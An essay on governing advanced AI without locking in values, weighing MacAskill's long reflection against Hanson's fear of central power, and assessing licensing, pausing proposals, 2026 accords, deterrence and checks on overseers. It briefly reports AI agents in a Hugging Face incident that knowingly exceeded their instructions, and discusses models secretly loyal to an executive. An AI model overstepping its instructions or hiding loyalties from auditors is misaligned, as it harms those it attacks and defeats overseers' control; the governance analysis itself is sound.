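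Fixing the rules of a debate to keep its outcome open is not a contradiction, but someone has to enforce those rules. To enforce a population limit, someone would have to count the people in every country, decide whether copies of AI systems count as people, and punish a great power that exceeded the limit. Anyone with enough power to do this could also use it for many other purposes.

### The long reflection

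The long reflection would need the strongest enforcer of any of the proposals. It is a period in which humanity, having made itself safe from catastrophe, works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or settling other stars. Ord suggests that it might last "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Hanson (2021) rejects the idea in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*.

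MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the long reflection would give good arguments time to work before anyone took a drastic step. He thinks they are, unfortunately, a weak force among the many that shape moral beliefs. Patel asked whether, if today's values are the lucky result of a random process, another thousand years might make them worse. On a strict random walk, in which each step is as likely to improve values as to worsen them, more time would widen the range of possible results without changing the expected one. Values would be expected to worsen only if something pulled them back towards a worse average. MacAskill answered that moral progress generally isn't a random walk, because argument has some influence on it.

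A long reflection would require peace between the great powers, or someone able to impose it. It would also require a way to stop every country and company from sending settlers to another star, since a single launch might be irreversible. People would have to remain free to argue throughout, including for ending the arrangement.

Whoever kept the peace during a long reflection would have to stay trustworthy throughout. To have a 90 per cent chance that nobody captured that guardian in 300 years, the yearly risk of capture could be no higher than about 1 in 2,850, or about 1 in 9.5 million if the reflection lasted a million years. A longer reflection would let good arguments spread further, but it would also leave more time for someone to seize control.

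### Hanson's objection to central powers

Hanson notes that MacAskill endorses regulations against competition between values but none against conquest. Limiting competition between nations, or holding the world steady while people deliberate, requires someone who can overrule every nation. A conqueror would need the same ability. Protecting the world from selection by competition could therefore make conquest easier, and Hanson complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

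Hanson also worries about "global mobs", which presumably means worldwide opinion strong enough to punish anyone who deviates from it. Such pressure could act as a central power and lock in a civilisation's values without a government or any other ruler.

Hanson guesses that competition may make values converge in the long run, but that they would converge much faster if central organisations or mobs regulated it. He thinks many people want to limit competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He thinks they would use power to protect those values if they had it. He credits MacAskill with being less sure that current values are best, and grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt. But he expects little from it, because he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

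The point about conquest is hard to answer. An agency able to stop any launch from Earth could probably also crush a rebellion, and the job would attract the sort of people MacAskill fears as world dictators. The claim about speed is only a guess, and it depends on what the regulator does. Regulation can preserve variety, as when an antitrust authority breaks a monopoly into several companies. But antitrust authorities answer to courts and legislatures that they can't abolish. A world regulator would need similar checks, and there would be no outside power left to provide them.

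### What competition would choose

MacAskill can reply that unregulated competition also selects values, including some that nobody chose. Suppose some companies run by AI systems spend nothing on art or leisure, reinvest everything and grow slightly faster than the rest. They might eventually own most of the economy, even if none of their founders wanted a world without art.

This shows that leaving things alone is not neutral, but not that a central power would choose better. Hanson could add that a central power can make the same mistake everywhere at once, while competition usually leaves many different groups alive for a long time. But if growth became so fast that one bloc could outgrow everyone else within a few years, competition itself would create the dominant power Hanson fears. His case against regulation therefore depends heavily on his doubt that anyone could get that far ahead.

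People also disagree about how bad it would be if their descendants had very different values. Someone who would accept this loses little if the long reflection never happens, but someone who thinks most possible values would make the future nearly worthless may accept some risk of tyranny to avoid them.

There are alternatives to both a world regulator and a free-for-all. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, an essay on MacAskill's book, argues that values can stay varied without permanent war, and that anyone who fears rigidity should think about the practices and institutions that prevent empire. It criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and taking little interest in such institutions. Current proposals for governing AI, like institutions in general, differ greatly in who gains power from them, who can check those people, and whether anyone can undo the result.

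### Licensing and restricted access

Licensing would require developers to get a government's permission to train or release the most capable models, and access restrictions would limit who could use them. Both could keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and criminals, but they would give power to the officials who grant permission and to the companies that receive it.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons and that the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable. But he warns that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. He would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that confining powerful AI to a few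 developers creates single points of failure, and that society should instead become more resilient to misuse.

Power might become concentrated even without licensing. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that more intelligent AI has required ever more computing, data and electricity, which few can afford, and warns that concentrated power could be the "default path". Trained models cost much less to run than to make, so their capabilities could still spread widely if the owners allowed it. A rule that kept the public on far weaker models for years would therefore centralise power more than one requiring every developer to pass a safety test.

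The danger also depends on how much discretion the licensing agency has. If it could refuse a licence only when a model failed a published test, such as one for help with making pathogens, controlling the agency would be of limited use to a tyrant. An agency that could refuse a licence whenever a use seemed inappropriate could cripple the government's opponents. The agency might also be slow to announce that AI had become safe, because it would then lose much of its importance. Courts could overrule the agency and a legislature could abolish it, but the licensed companies would keep whatever lead they had built up.

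### Open release

Developers could instead let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No company or agency could then cut off a dissident or a rival country from it. But nobody could recall the model if it turned out to help with mass murder, so in this respect open release is the least reversible of the proposals.

Open release of AI models equalises power less than it seems to, because running a model requires chips. A government with a million chips can run 100,000 times as many copies of an open model as a laboratory with ten. Open release weakens a monopoly on the models, but the owners of the largest data centres would still have the largest AI workforce.

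### One joint international project

Several countries could pool their work in a single AI project. Without a race, they would have less reason to neglect safety, and they could monitor one another. But the people who governed the project would gain enormous power, and no rival would have comparable AI to resist them with.

Suppose any one project has a 5 per cent chance of being taken over by a small group. If it is the only project, the group would then face no rivals. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one is taken over rises to about 23 per cent, but the group would usually still face the other four. Separate projects are therefore safer only if the others can contain the one taken over.

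A treaty could let members leave the project, but that right would mean little to a country without its own chips, engineers and copy of the model. To make the project reversible, its founders would have to ensure each member had enough of these to start again. They would also have to guard the extra copies, since a thief would need to steal only one.

### A pause or a slower pace

How a pause affects the balance of power depends on whom it binds. A pause that binds all the leading developers lets the others catch up, while one that binds only half of them lets the other half pull ahead. A pause in one country needs little more than ordinary law, but a worldwide pause would need inspectors in every large data centre and some way to deal with a government that refused to admit them.

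In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could cause a catastrophe. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He wants every leading developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. On its own, Anthropic could commit only to the evaluators. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

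The plan would also help some countries against others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that China doesn't overtake the United States and its allies while they slow down. Davidson considers an American-led bloc that restricts chip exports the most likely candidate to outgrow the rest of the world. Pacing could make AI safer while also making that outcome more likely.

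In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the general pace of development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to companies at the frontier. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next one, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set the capability levels at which developers had to show matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not propose specific levels.

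The regulator would gain the most power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but his point is good.

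Amodei says that states should be free to set stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they obey the law, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These checks restrain companies but not the federal agency that could block their models. A state can't unblock a model that the agency has blocked, and a lawsuit against a developer doesn't stop an official from favouring its rival. To restrain the agency, Congress would need to add a right of appeal and an expiry date for its powers.

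Other critics want much more. As a first step, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this almost worthless and thinks developers need to stop. In his example, AI becomes dangerous after six more generations of models, so 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

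Hanson's objection applies strongly to a permanent ban but barely to a two-week wait. Congress could repeal an American ban, but to keep anyone from building superintelligence, some authority would have to enforce the ban in every country for as long as it lasted. People who consider the danger extreme may accept such an authority, but they would still need to explain how to keep it from using its inspectors and weapons for other purposes.

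### What the agreements of 2026 require

No agreement reached in 2026 grants anything close to that kind of power. On 29 September President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

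| Step | What the participants agreed to do | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, promised by Anthropic and then OpenAI | Give outside experts access like that of employees | Their public promise |
| White House accord | Monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and put an independent board committee in charge | Reputation and political pressure |
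| US–China dialogue | Talk about AI risks and set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents | Each government's interest in continuing |
| Anthropic's measures of November | Delay early training of its next model by at least six weeks, and try the 14-day wait | Its own decision, which it can change |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking, but not the use of AI to seize power. The six companies also agreed to meet to set standards, which might later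 become law. That would give them a head start in writing the rules for future competitors.

The promise about evaluators is already proving difficult to carry out. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A letter from AI company employees, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, could only urge their employers to act.

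The diplomatic steps are equally modest. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but neither government has promised to slow AI development.

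These agreements leave companies and governments about as powerful as they were, so Hanson would have little reason to fear them. They also do little to prevent lock-in. An auditor who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to a chief executive could tell the company's board, but the accord would give the auditor no power to stop the model's use.

Anthropic's delay also shows the disadvantage of acting alone. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back new frontier releases. If American developers were six months ahead of China's, a six-week delay by all the American developers would reduce that lead by a quarter.

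### Deterrence between states

States could also restrain one another without a common authority. Each great power might threaten to sabotage any foreign project that was about to give its owner control of the world, for example by hacking its data centres or cutting off their electricity. Existing military powers would keep their influence, and any of them could withdraw its threat.

The threat of sabotage would work only if a state could tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one in time. A government might escape sabotage by moving its data centres underground or scattering them, and it might start a war if it misread a rival's work. Deterrence would also not protect people from their own governments, because three great powers could keep one another from ruling the world while each locked in its own ideology at home.

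### AI systems that refuse to help

People plotting to seize power used to need help from many others, who could refuse. Developers could restore part of that protection by building AI systems that refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. The company wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such plots have needed. Claude is meant to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

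Rules like these need no new authority, but they give the companies that write them a say in what counts as legitimate. A company can also rewrite its rules or train another model without them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. A head of state might also demand an unrestricted version for the army. Auditors would therefore need to check the models that companies and governments use internally, as well as those that companies sell.

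A written rule doesn't guarantee that AI systems will follow it either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face generally understood that they were exceeding their instructions, and most carried on. A rule that AI systems always followed would raise the lock-in paradox again. If every AI system in the 18th century had refused to help people take power illegally, it might have refused to help the American revolutionaries or the enslaved people who rebelled in Haiti. Developers need to be able to revise their idea of legitimacy, but a would-be dictator would use the same ability to remove the rule.

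### Shared power and rights for AI systems

Carlsmith's preference for checks and balances also suggests that a constitution could divide control of AI as it already divides control of government. The legislature, courts and executive could use AI systems from different developers, and any large domestic operation by military AI could require approval from more than one branch. No branch would gain power over the others. But people who already controlled the best systems would have to agree to give up some of that control, and they would have less reason to agree as their lead grew.

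Freeing AI systems or giving them legal rights, as Hanson and Barnett suggest, would extend power-sharing to the systems themselves. Rights to own property and make contracts need only ordinary courts, and would give AI systems something to lose by rebelling. Voting rights could centralise control, because developers can copy AI systems. In a country with 10 million human voters, a company running 11 million copies of one model could control every election if each copy had a vote.

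Property rights might also let AI systems gradually acquire most of the economy. Such rights could be hard to take back, since doing so would be unjust if the systems had interests and dangerous if they had become powerful. Governments could begin with narrow rights, such as payment for work or protection from harmful experiments, and learn from the results before granting more.

### Designs that answer both sides

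MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to prevent a disaster, and Hanson wants some assurance that they won't last forever. Time limits, several independent vetoes and guaranteed means of revision come closest to satisfying both.

Time limits end a person's power unless others renew it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months to deal with emergencies, and for about three centuries they generally gave up their power on time. But in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A time limit protects people only while someone else is strong enough to enforce it, and an army of AI systems loyal to the person in power could leave no one strong enough to do so.

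Vetoes can protect people against a central power or help to entrench it, depending on what happens when overseers disagree. Suppose five independent bodies oversee a world AI agency that is no longer needed, and each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising this. If all five must agree to close the agency, it has a 67 per cent chance of surviving. If all five must agree to renew it, that chance falls to about 0.03 per cent.

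The stricter rule could also close a useful agency. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to renew it, the chance of at least one refusal would be 41 per cent. Requiring two refusals would cut the chance of closure to about 8 per cent, while an unneeded agency would still have less than a 1 per cent chance of survival. These figures assume that the five bodies judge independently. If they all took advice from the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model could decide every vote.

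Guaranteed revision means that people can change even the rules meant to protect them, through a procedure that those in power can't cancel. Germany's constitution, for example, has unamendable parts but lets the German people replace it with a new one. A long reflection could work similarly. Several powers could ban certain irreversible steps, such as settling other stars, for 20 years at a time, rather than create a guardian for a million years. The ban would lapse unless most of the powers renewed it. This would answer much of Hanson's objection but give MacAskill less security, because one failed renewal might let somebody take a step that nobody could undo.

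No one has tried this combination on advanced AI. Embedded evaluators have no veto, and nobody knows whether several overseers could remain independent if they all relied on AI for advice. Researchers could begin to study that now by hiding the same flaw in a test model and checking whether auditors who use AI tools from different developers make the same mistakes. It would be much harder to test whether an expiry date would bind a ruler whose police and soldiers were machines.
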